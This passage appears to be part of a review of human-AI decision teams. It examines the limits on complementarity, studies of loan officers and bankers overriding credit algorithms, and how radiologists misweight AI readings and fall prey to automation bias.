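| 0.7 | 88.0% |

The first AI's four groups, with six X-rays that both members get wrong, correspond to a correlation of about 0.5. A perfect referee would score 94%, but the best combination of their scores reaches less than 89%. With the better AI, the same calculation gives 95.4%, compared with 95% for the AI alone. Real people may not achieve even these small gains, because they make mistakes when they combine two estimates.

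In the picture experiments, Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and an AI, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two AIs. A person therefore adds more independent judgement to an AI than a second AI would. They also found that a person paired with a weak AI did not always do better than two people. A hospital with a mediocre model should therefore also compare a doctor using the model with two doctors working together.

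They define complementarity as a mixed pair beating both a pair of people and a pair of AIs, so their results do not show how often such a pair beats the AI alone. The formula also assumes that a member's scores have the same bell-shaped spread on all cases. It does not describe a radiologist who is usually less accurate than the AI but has an old X-ray that settles the question for a few patients. She can add much more for those patients than the table suggests.

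### The no-free-lunch theorem

The statistical model has learned from past cases how the person's and the AI's scores relate to each other. A doctor who looks at a probability on a screen usually has no such record. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, asked what a team can guarantee without one. They assume that:

- the decision is yes or no, and all errors count equally;
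- the person and the AI both state calibrated probabilities;
- a fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a decision, without any other information.

Peng and colleagues call a rule for combining the two members' judgments reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate member on any set of cases. This is a far lower standard than complementary team performance. They proved that a reliable rule must follow the same member practically all the time, because any other rule will do worse than both members on some set of cases.

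An example built with the method of their proof shows how this can happen. A doctor and an AI estimate the probability of pneumonia for 100 patients:

| Patients | AI's estimate | Doctor's estimate | Patients with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 12 | 80% | 100% | 12 |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | 2 |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | 0 |
| 12 | 100% | 80% | 12 |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | 2 |
| 66 | certain and right | certain and right | any number |

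The AI and the doctor are both calibrated. The AI gives an estimate of 80% to 15 patients, of whom 12 are ill, and 40% to five, of whom two are ill. The doctor's estimates have the same totals, though not always for the same patients. If each answers yes above 50%, each makes five errors. For six patients, one member's estimate is 80% and the other's is 40%, and none of the six is ill. If the hospital follows whoever is more confident, meaning whoever's estimate is further from 50%, it answers yes for all six. That is six errors on these patients alone, more than either member makes in total. Averaging the two estimates gives 60% for these patients and leads to the same errors.

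The AI's 80% is correct on average across all the patients who receive it, but none of those the doctor puts at 40% is ill. The team needs to know how often each member is right when the other disagrees, and calibration only measures how often each is right overall. If the hospital had recorded both estimates and the outcomes for earlier patients, it could have learned that patients with this combination are healthy, and it would have made no errors.

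The exception is when a calibrated member gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. That prediction is always right, so the team can safely follow it. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one member normally decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors. The bank adviser who knows that a severance payment covers the gap in income comes close to this position. Being 95% sure is not enough for the guarantee, because the member may be right less than 95% of the time when the other member disagrees. People can also be wrong when they feel certain.

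The theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible set of cases, but it does not show that teams usually fail, and averaging may well work on a particular hospital's cases. Peng and colleagues explain that successful methods of combining judgements rely on something the theorem does not assume. Majority votes work when the voters err independently, and other methods learn from past results whom to trust and when. Nobody can make a doctor's errors independent of an AI's, so a team has to learn from joint records. Whether a guarantee is possible also depends on how the team measures success. Averaging never does worse than the less accurate member if the team measures the squared error of a probability instead of counting wrong decisions. The theorem does not obviously extend to questions with more than two answers.

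### When a gain in accuracy is worth having

The four-group calculation treats all errors alike. If the hospital again counts a missed disease as being as bad as ten false alarms, the doctor's overrides can improve the overall result even if most of them are wrong. A hospital should therefore sort ill and healthy patients into the four groups separately, then weight the results accordingly.

Accuracy also leaves out what a gain costs, and Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting the cost:

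net gain = min { *L*(person), *L*(AI) } − *L*(team) − *λc*,

where *L* is the error, *c* is the cost of the collaboration, and *λ* is the smallest improvement that the organisation demands per unit of cost. Suppose a team makes 10 errors per hundred scans where the AI alone makes 12, and the doctor spends one minute on each scan. If the hospital wants at least one error avoided per hour of her time, the 100 minutes have to save 1.67 errors. They save two, so the net gain is 0.33 errors. At two minutes per scan it would be negative.

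Ferrario and colleagues describe a forensic laboratory where an examiner's conclusions usually match those of a speaker-recognition tool. Working through a case with the tool improves the result slightly, but the examiner has to document every extra step well enough to withstand cross-examination, which delays investigations and hearings. The laboratory is better off maintaining quality through peer review and strict limits on when it uses the tool.

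The organisation has to choose *λ*, which is the hardest judgement in the formula. It can set a policy, borrow a threshold from health economics or consult the people affected, and two hospitals may reasonably choose different values. A hospital that calls its team worthwhile should therefore publish its *λ* and its reasons. It also has to repeat the calculation when the AI, the doctors or the patients change, because all of these figures come from past cases.

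## Financial decisions: what loan officers and bankers add to a model

A loan officer can improve on a model by having information the model lacks or by using the same information better. The officer must also use that advantage for the bank's benefit, which a bonus scheme or a personal connection can discourage. Researchers can use lenders' records to check how often officers improve on the model. Experiments that compare officers with an algorithm show what each could contribute to a team, and studies of officers who can change a model's recommendation show how the team uses those contributions.

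### Car loans assigned at random

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States. The lender competes in auctions to buy loans from car dealers. Its underwriters, who assess applications and set the terms, need an interest rate low enough to win the loan but high enough to cover the risk. In 2013 the lender introduced an automated system and randomly assigned each application to it or to a human underwriter. About two million applications led to 140,000 loans.

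The human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% of the amount lent. The algorithm's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, an improvement of 10.2%, and their default rate was 1.6 points lower, a reduction of 6.8%. Their interest rates were also 0.44 points higher. Nearly half of the loans came from the algorithm, so it did not achieve these results by lending to far fewer people.

The algorithm was simple by today's standards. According to Jansen and colleagues, it was a regression equation, which adds up risk factors such as income and credit score with fixed weights. The human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers and set one rate for each tier. Some of the algorithm's lead may therefore come from finer pricing, which the guidelines did not allow.

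The lead was largest for the riskiest borrowers. The table shows the difference in profit, in percentage points, between the algorithm's loans and the human underwriters' loans, by credit score and debt-to-income ratio.

| | Low credit score | Medium credit score | High credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 5.31 | 3.52 | 2.44 |
| Medium debt | 3.98 | 2.92 | 2.45 |
| Low debt | 2.39 | 1.77 | 2.64 |

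Jansen and colleagues also measured each loan's complexity by how far default forecasts tend to miss for loans of that type. The human underwriters' results fell sharply on complex loans, while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. In the table, the algorithm leads by more than two points even among borrowers with high credit scores, although the published summary describes the two as similar on simple, low-risk loans.

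Besides complexity, another explanation for the gap is the underwriters' own interests. The lender required a special exception and a higher rate for risky borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Jansen and colleagues found that human underwriters made an unusually large number of loans just below this limit. Those borrowers had lower credit scores, more debt and more past bankruptcies, yet the underwriters gave them especially low rates. After three years, the default rate on loans just below the limit was 8 percentage points lower for the algorithm's loans than for the underwriters' loans.

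In a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, Indarte (2021) points out that the underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. An underwriter who gets a risky loan under the limit may understand the risk and want the contract anyway. Complex loans may also be easier to manipulate, in which case pay partly explains the gap on those loans. A lender needs to know whether the problem is pay or analytical skill, because it can change a bonus scheme much more easily than it can improve how people analyse complicated files.

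Indarte also notes that the data cover only loans the lender made. Without data on rejected applicants, nobody can check directly that the random assignment produced two similar groups. The result may not apply to small-business lending, where conversations with the borrower matter more. It also does not show how well an algorithm performs when conditions change suddenly, which *When Models Fail* examines for car loans during the COVID-19 pandemic.

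### How loan officers read the figures

*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) examines the officers' reasoning more closely, using data on more than 30,000 loans that a Chinese lender made to small businesses between 2011 and 2015. The lender had no algorithm for rating borrowers at the time and assigned borrowers to officers at random. It charged everyone about the same rate, 24% to 25% a year, so the officer's main decision was how much to lend. Officers saw a file of hard information on each borrower, such as accounts and personal details, and could phone the borrower to find out more.

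Liu trained a machine-learning model on some of the loans to predict repayment. On the remaining loans, he tested a rule that gave larger amounts to borrowers the model predicted would repay. The rule would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38%. That figure was calculated from past loans, so it is weaker evidence than the car-loan experiment, but the data also show where the officers made mistakes.

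He trained further models to imitate each officer's decisions from the file alone. The officers used between 25 and 56 of the 147 items in the file that helped to predict repayment, and they combined them in a simple way. A weighted sum of those items accounted for close to 90% of the variation in their decisions, as reproduced by the imitating models. A weighted sum of all 147 items accounted for only 66% of the variation in the repayment model's predictions, because that model also used combinations and thresholds that a sum misses.

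The officers also overreacted to striking figures, such as a very bad number in the accounts. Liu found such figures in 28.1% of the files of borrowers who defaulted and in 15.8% of the others. If ten of every hundred borrowers default, about 17 of the hundred will have a striking figure, and only about three of those 17 will default. A striking figure therefore raises the risk of default from 10% to roughly 17%. This justifies some caution, but the officers cut these borrowers' loans by more than the risk warranted.

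The same striking figures also prompted officers to gather more soft information, which Liu measured as the part of each decision that the file could not explain. This soft information strongly predicted repayment. A call about a sudden jump in cash flow can reveal whether the business is growing or had one lucky month, while a call about ordinary figures reveals little. A bank that hides unusual figures to stop its officers from overreacting may therefore also lose the information they would have gathered by calling about those figures.

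Some corrections to a model don't involve soft information. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examines a bank whose managers often changed the risk ratings that a scorecard had given to business loans. Fairly simple algorithms reproduced the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy. The managers relied mainly on financial figures and gave less weight to qualitative factors, such as how well the borrower's business was run. They mostly changed the ratings of loans in the middle of the risk range, and some changes made up for the scorecard's failure to distinguish between industries. A bank could build that kind of correction into the scorecard and save its managers the work. It should first check the corrections against repayments, because the scorecard would also copy any mistakes the managers made.

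*Why hire loan officers*, a VoxEU article that the World Economic Forum (2014) republished, used data on about 32,000 borrowers at a Chinese lender and concluded that the lender's officers were worth employing despite their biases. Lenders' models have improved much since then. For a bank that already has a good model, the useful comparison is between the model's recommendations and the decisions officers make after seeing them.

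### A slider for adjusting credit lines

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with 428 suppliers that offered trade credit, meaning they let customers pay later. The suppliers used Credit2B, a platform whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay late. The platform uses this prediction to calculate a credit score and a recommended credit line. The researchers worked with the platform to give a random half of the suppliers a slider, initially set to the recommended amount, that let them raise or lower the line.

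The other suppliers could still lend more or less than the platform recommended, so the experiment compares more discretion with less, not a team with a model alone. Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommendations by 18% more than the others did. They mostly shifted credit between customers without expanding the total. Their increases were larger on average than their cuts, so they seem to have used the slider largely to lend more to customers whom the model had underrated.

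On average, customers' later payments and credit scores improved more when their suppliers had the slider. But all of the extra improvement came from private firms with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. For all other customers, including private firms that used social media, Costello and colleagues found no distinguishable difference in performance.

Here, personal relationships helped only in judging firms about which almost no information was public. Economists have usually assumed that such relationships help lenders judge small private firms in general. A supplier's personal knowledge loses its value once a model has the same facts from another source, so it will probably matter for fewer borrowers as models gain access to more data.

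The slider had a different effect where several suppliers competed for the same customer. Suppliers who had it took on worse credit risks, but their sales orders also grew more. They may have accepted some late payments to win business, while the platform's model predicted only late payment. A bank that looked only at defaults would call these decisions mistakes, but the extra sales may have justified the risk. The experiment was too short to show whether they did in the long run.

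### Loan officers with the final say

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. Loan officers made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the lender could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their risk, and the AI rejected so many applicants that the company's growth suffered. The company then hired new officers and gave them the final say over the AI's recommendations.

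The AI uses more than 20,000 variables, including credit records and consumption data. It recommends approval or refusal and, in either case, an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the customer officer who handled the application, and makes the decision. Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them, and the officers were more generous than the AI on amount, interest rate and term.

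| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit line | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Annual interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

To measure what the officers added, Chen and colleagues calculated

contribution = 100 × (profit on the officer's terms − estimated profit on the AI's terms) / amount borrowed.

In one case the AI recommended a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the company made 5,933 yuan. The AI's credit line was half as large, so Chen and colleagues assumed that the borrower would have drawn half as much and repaid it on the same schedule. On those assumptions, the company would have made 3,491 yuan on the AI's terms. The officer's contribution was therefore 2,442 yuan, or 2.4% of the amount borrowed.

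Across all the loans, the average contribution was −0.5%, although the median was almost zero and 52% of the contributions were positive. The average was negative because the losses were larger than the gains. Even after Chen and colleagues trimmed the most extreme values, the worst contribution was −27% and the best was +11%. A larger loan brings in extra interest if the borrower repays, but it can lose much of the extra principal if the borrower defaults. An officer can therefore be right more often than wrong and still cost the company money, so a bank should judge its officers' changes by their total effect on profit rather than by how many turned out well.

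The average does not show whether the company was right to bring officers back. For the 61% of loans that the AI had recommended refusing, Chen and colleagues calculated the profit as if the AI had granted the loan on terms it chose. If the AI had still been deciding alone, the company would not have made these loans. If they were profitable and the company had no better use for the money, the officers added profit that the −0.5% does not include.

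### What helps and what hurts an officer's decisions

Chen and colleagues then looked for loan features associated with a better or worse contribution. The last column of the table compares loans with and without each feature.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's comment mentions family support | 7.7% | +0.86 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit | 8.3% | +0.60 |
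| Comment is unusually long | 26.9% | +0.52 |
| Comment describes suppliers or customers | 2.4% | +0.51 |
| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1.05 |
| Rate no higher than the customer officer suggested | 17.3% | −0.93 |
| Officer is behind the usual pace of approvals | 55.1% | −0.70 |
| Approval in the last working hour on Friday | 2.9% | −0.63 |
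| Borrower owes money to other lenders | 38.3% | −1.39 |
| Officer has little recent experience of the industry | 21.6% | −0.68 |
| Approval in the half hour before dinner | 8.0% | −0.37 |
| Approval during the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.24 |

The first five features are signs of soft information. One officer wrote that a borrower with a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff, which makes the lawsuit much less worrying. Another borrower's son was willing to help pay the interest. A third borrower's credit arrangement with a large company did not appear in full in the online credit report. In each case the officer learned a fact that added to the data or changed its meaning.

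The next four concern personal ties and targets. Officers may be lenient with people from their own province. Customer officers, who bring in applicants, like to offer low rates. When a loan officer sets a rate at or below the one a customer officer suggested, Chen and colleagues suspect a personal connection, though they have no direct evidence of one. There is clearer evidence of pressure, since officers who approved more loans were likely to get a higher bonus, and the company had put up a large screen in their meeting room that showed everyone's progress in real time.

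The last four features are meant to capture complexity and fatigue. If a borrower has debts elsewhere, the officer has to work out which lender has first claim on the money and whether the business can repay all its loans. The AI may be better at this. But borrowers with other debts may also default more often, in which case the officers' larger loans would lose more money even if the officers weren't confused. The two fatigue effects are small, and neither was statistically significant when Chen and colleagues analysed all the features together.

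Each of these features, even combined with the month, the industry and the identity of the officer, explains only about 1% to 2% of the differences between contributions, so none is much help in judging a particular loan. They are more useful for setting rules. When officers approved a loan against the AI's advice, soft information helped them more than it did on other loans, and complexity hurt them more. A bank could therefore require officers to record a specific fact that the AI lacked before they overrule a refusal, and send applicants with several other loans to a more experienced colleague. It would have to check some of the recorded facts, because officers under pressure to approve loans would soon learn what to write to justify an approval.

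### What a new pay rule changed

Until July 2024 the company paid its officers a salary and a bonus without a formal rule for judging their work. The new rule gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and to the default rate of the loans they had approved in the previous 12 months. Chen and colleagues compared loans from the two halves of the year.

Soft information became more valuable under the new rule, with larger gains from long comments, family support and explained lawsuits. Coming from the same province and approving loans late on a Friday no longer had a significant effect. Officers who were behind the usual pace still made worse decisions, which is not surprising because half of the evaluation still depended on the number of approvals.

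Complexity did more harm than before, and fatigue had a significant effect only in the second half of the year. Chen and colleagues think officers found the decisions more tiring once they had to worry about quality. If so, a bank that makes its officers answer for defaults should also give them fewer cases or more time. The average officer at this company approved 792 loans in 2024 and also handled applications that were refused.

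The evidence for the pay rule would be stronger if the company had introduced it for only some of its officers, because other things may have changed during 2024, including the officers' experience with the AI. The study also leaves out loans that had not yet matured, which probably excludes more of the later loans than the earlier ones.

### Would the borrower have defaulted on the AI's terms?

In a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu objects that the profit on the AI's terms is hypothetical, because nobody observed what the borrowers would have done with the loans the AI recommended. Chen and colleagues assume that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's loan would also have defaulted on the AI's, although the AI's loan was usually smaller, shorter and more expensive.

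Suppose the AI recommends lending a shop owner 100,000 yuan and the officer lends her 200,000. She defaults, but she could have repaid the smaller loan. The officer's decision caused the whole loss, yet the calculation counts the shop owner as defaulting on the AI's loan too. It therefore underestimates the profit on the AI's terms and overstates the officer's contribution. The calculation can also overestimate that profit, because officers charged lower rates than the AI recommended, and a borrower who repaid at 14% might have defaulted at 18%.

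Liu also objects that the study includes only loans that officers approved, an example of the selective labels problem. If an officer refused a good borrower whom the AI would have accepted, the study doesn't count the lost profit. Liu expects this omission to exaggerate the benefit of soft information, since the comments mostly record good news about borrowers whom the officer had decided to accept. He suggests that the researchers report what share of applicants the AI accepted and the officers refused. A share below 5% would be a small concern, while 20% to 30% would call for much more caution.

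Chen and colleagues checked their results in two ways. First, they replaced the AI's recommended rates for applicants it would have refused with the average rate on the previous month's loans, because the AI's rates were often so high that the applicants might not have accepted them. Second, they tried a statistical model that relates the two profits to each other instead of subtracting one from the other. The effects of soft information, ties and complexity changed little, except that the result for comments about suppliers and customers was weaker.

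Neither check lets the chance of default vary with the terms of the loan, so neither resolves Liu's main objection. Chen and colleagues argue that errors in the estimated profit are unlikely to be related to the features in the table. But when they compared the officers' changes to the terms, the size of the loan accounted for 89% of what their statistical model could explain. If officers lend more to people from their own province, for example, an error about how size affects default will distort the estimated effect of sharing a province. Liu proposes estimating the probability of default from the amount, rate and term, and then recalculating the AI's profit. Until then, the signs in the table are more believable than the exact figures, and the −0.5% average could be too high or too low.

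### Human review of an algorithm's interest rates

At LendingClub, a large American platform for loans between individuals, an algorithm set each borrower's interest rate, and staff then reviewed some of the applications. The platform picked some borrowers for review at random, even when they did not need it. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) used applications from 2007 to 2020 to compare reviewed and unreviewed borrowers with identical credit profiles.

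The reviewed borrowers received significantly higher rates, and the part of the rate that came from the human review predicted default beyond what the AI's rate predicted. Woo and colleagues concluded that this was mainly because the reviewers had recognised risks that the AI had missed. Higher rates can also cause default by raising payments, so they used a funding shock that hit the platform in 2016 to separate the two explanations.

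They believe the reviewers saw the same information as the AI but interpreted it differently. If so, people can help even without soft information, as long as their errors differ enough from the model's. But it is hard to rule out that some reviewers learned something new when they verified an application. The comparison also depends on the matching, because the platform did not choose all of the reviewed borrowers at random.

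Predicting default better does not necessarily make a lender more profitable. Woo and colleagues suggest that the reviewers raised rates partly as a precaution, because they may have had their own reasons to avoid defaults or distrusted the AI. If they raised rates too far, some good borrowers would have gone elsewhere. The car lender's underwriters, who were paid for each contract, had lowered rates. A lender could use the reviewers' knowledge without their caution by adding their adjustments to its model as an input and learning from past repayments how much weight to give them.

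### A banker's name on investment advice

Bankers can also matter because customers listen to them. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large German savings bank that was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. They trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict default, and it was right about 73% of the time on new loans. Then 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then with the AI's risk rating, and recommended for or against investing. The researchers picked two of each banker's recommendations at random and paid €10 for each correct one.

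The bankers' final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that giving a banker the final say did not compromise the quality of the advice. But with so few bankers, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2. It does not establish that the bankers were as accurate as the AI, and there is no evidence that they were more accurate.

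The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. Since the team lost 3 points, the bankers were right in about 13.5 of every 30 such cases and wrong in 16.5. Not all of these differences were deliberate overrides, because the bankers saw the AI's risk rating but not its recommendation.

In the second part of the experiment, 130 of the bank's customers decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, once on their own and once after receiving advice. One group was told that the advice came from an AI, and another that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group received the same advice as the second but was told only about the banker. For four of the loans, the AI's advice and the joint advice were identical. Customers followed this advice in 79.2% of cases when they thought a banker had been involved and in 68.3% when they thought it came from the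 AI alone.

Customers followed the joint advice about as often when they did not know an AI was involved, so they did not seem to think that a banker and an AI made a better team. The banker's involvement mattered more for risky investments. In a further online experiment, Yang and colleagues found that the banker's involvement increased people's emotional trust in the advice, but found no evidence that people followed the advice because they expected it to be more accurate.

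The joint advice and the AI's advice were each right for seven of the ten loans, so customers who followed the advice more closely earned more. A bank in this position has a reason to keep a banker in the process even if the banker doesn't make the advice more accurate, because customers benefit from good advice only if they follow it. But the same trust would also make them follow bad advice more closely. Customers cannot tell from the banker's presence whether the banker improved the AI's recommendation, so the bank has to measure that before it puts a banker's name on the advice.

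## Medical images: how radiologists weigh an AI's reading

A loan officer who overrules a model often knows something about the borrower that the model doesn't. Radiologists have less of this advantage. They may know the patient's history, but they and the AI look at the same image, so the AI often reports something they have already seen. To use the AI well, they have to judge both how accurate it is and how much it adds to their own reading.

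### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Radiologists have had to decide how much weight to give a computer's reading since the late 1990s. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, for the radiologist to look at again. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, the US Food and Drug Administration first approved it for mammography in 1998, and the public insurer Medicare was paying for it by 2002. By 2008, American radiologists were using it on 74% of mammograms.

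Early experiments gave some reason for optimism. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms, including 31 from women who had screened negative but developed cancer before their next screening. The radiologists identified the cancer in 32.2% of readings without CAD and 42.1% with it. But the share of healthy women they called back also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%. The software had marked 82% of the healthy women's mammograms, so the radiologists had to dismiss many false alarms.

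Large studies of everyday screening found no clear benefit from CAD. Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared screening centres before and after they introduced CAD, using American records from 1998 to 2002. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the number of biopsies rose by about a fifth, while the increase in sensitivity was small enough to be due to chance. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, still predicted that CAD would become increasingly important if its designers dealt with some neglected problems. But Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with CAD with about 130,000 read without it, and found no benefit. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost the same.

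The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane blames both CAD itself and the way hospitals evaluated and used it. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he warns that the same could happen with today's AI. The CAD studies can't settle whether he is right, because the software was weak and produced many false alarms. A better test requires an AI more accurate than most of the radiologists who use it.

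### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image to estimate the probability of each of several abnormalities.

The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers switched two further kinds of information on and off, which produced four conditions:

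- the X-ray alone;
- the X-ray and the AI's probabilities;
- the X-ray and the patient's history, meaning the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results;
- the X-ray with both.

Beforehand, the radiologists read about the AI's accuracy and saw its output for 50 example patients. For each abnormality, they set a slider to the probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

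One group of 159 radiologists read different patients in each condition. A second group of 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. In the second and third groups, the researchers could see how the AI changed each radiologist's opinion of the same patient.

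Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, and doctors usually order further tests only for patients they already suspect have a disease. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five experienced chest specialists to read every case, and counted an abnormality as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with those specialists. The main results also held when the researchers included only cases where the specialists' verdict was clear.

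The main analysis covers two broad categories, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A formula that optimally combined a radiologist's unaided reading with the AI's reached 0.88, so there was room for complementary team performance.

Having the patient's history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the specialists' verdicts on average. The AI's predictions did not significantly improve accuracy, although radiologists clearly paid attention to them. Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18% and made the radiologists about 4% slower.

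This average combines gains and losses. The AI improved accuracy when it gave an abnormality a very low probability, and when the radiologist had been unsure. It reduced accuracy when its estimate was in the middle of the range, and when the radiologist had already confidently ruled the abnormality out. A radiologist who combined the two readings correctly would not lose accuracy in any of these situations, because they could ignore the AI's reading whenever it was useless.

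### Two errors in combining the readings

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses to two errors. Radiologists give the AI's reading too little weight, and they treat it as independent of their own, as if the AI had examined something they hadn't seen. The second error is easiest to follow in odds, the probability that a patient is ill divided by the probability that the patient is healthy.

Suppose a patient has a 10% risk of pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray, so the odds are 1/9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones. This multiplies the odds by 6, giving 6/9, or a risk of 40%. The AI's reading is also six times as common among the ill. If the AI has detected something independent of the shadow, the odds rise by another factor of 6 to 4, and the risk is 80%. If the AI has detected the same shadow, its reading adds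 nothing and the risk stays at 40%. A radiologist who assumes independence will estimate 80% in both cases.

The first error, underweighting, shrinks the AI's factor. In a slightly simplified form, the equation that Agarwal and colleagues fitted to the radiologists' answers is

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's factor) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading).

Someone who combined the readings correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1, and would use the correct factor for the AI's reading given what they had already seen. The radiologists behaved as if *b* were 0.26 and *d* were 0.88. With *b* at 0.26, the AI's factor of 6 shrinks to 6^0.26, or about 1.6. If the radiologist gives her own reading full weight, the odds rise from 0.67 to 1.06, a risk of about 52%. Using 0.88 for *d* raises the risk only to 53%.

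| | Correct risk | Assuming independence | Assuming independence and underweighting the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has found independent evidence | 80% | 80% | 52% |
| AI has seen the same shadow | 40% | 80% | 52% |

The radiologist in the last column treats the AI's reading the same way in both rows, which gives it too little weight in the first and too much in the second. Telling her to trust the AI more would improve her estimate in the first row but worsen it in the second.

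Underweighting alone cannot explain why the AI sometimes did harm. A radiologist who makes only that error adjusts her estimate in the right direction but not far enough, which is still better than ignoring the AI. Assuming that the AI's reading is independent of her own can make her adjust in the wrong direction. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia and 900 are healthy. The radiologist sees a shadow in 60 of the ill and 90 of the healthy, so a patient with a shadow has a 40% risk, as before. The AI gives a moderate estimate to 20 of the ill and 90 of the healthy. That estimate is twice as common among the ill, so taken alone it doubles the odds of pneumonia.

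Among patients with a shadow, however, the AI gives most of the ill a high estimate. Only 15 of the 60 ill patients get a moderate one, compared with 45 of the 90 healthy patients. Of the 60 patients with both a shadow and a moderate estimate, 15 are ill, a risk of 25%. The moderate estimate lowers the risk from 40% because an ill patient with such a shadow would probably have received a higher one. A radiologist who assumes independence doubles the odds instead, raising the risk to 57%. If she also underweights the AI, she raises it to 44%. Both figures are further from 25% than the 40% she would have estimated without the AI.

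The radiologists in the experiment behaved much like this. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own probabilities on average, although correctly combining the two readings would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the readings by how assuming independence would affect them, and measured how the AI changed the radiologists' error, in percentage points.

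| Effect of assuming independence | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 |
| Right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 |

Weighted by their share of readings, these changes average to an increase of about 0.2 points. The AI helps a good deal in a quarter of the readings and does some harm in the rest, so a hospital that measured only the average would conclude that it makes hardly any difference.

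The case for the two errors is good but indirect. Nobody can observe what a radiologist noticed in an image, so the researchers inferred it from the probabilities the radiologist gave without the AI. Their equation fitted the answers far better when they assumed that radiologists ignore the overlap, but it predicted smaller gains and losses than those in the table. They also chose this analysis after registering their plan for the experiment. They did rule out one simple alternative, that fear of missing something makes radiologists only raise their estimates. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without the AI.

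### When the AI's suggestion is wrong

Experiments on automation bias seem to show the opposite problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

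| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made the mammogram look more suspicious than it was.

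These figures probably overstate how often radiologists follow wrong advice in practice. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI was simulated, and the first ten suggestions served to establish its credibility. The percentages also compare mammograms with correct suggestions to mammograms with wrong ones, so they don't show how many of the errors the radiologists would have made without a suggestion.

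In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Eye tracking recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases with the AI, 0.44 instead of 0.47, which suggests that the absence of a mark made the readers search less thoroughly.

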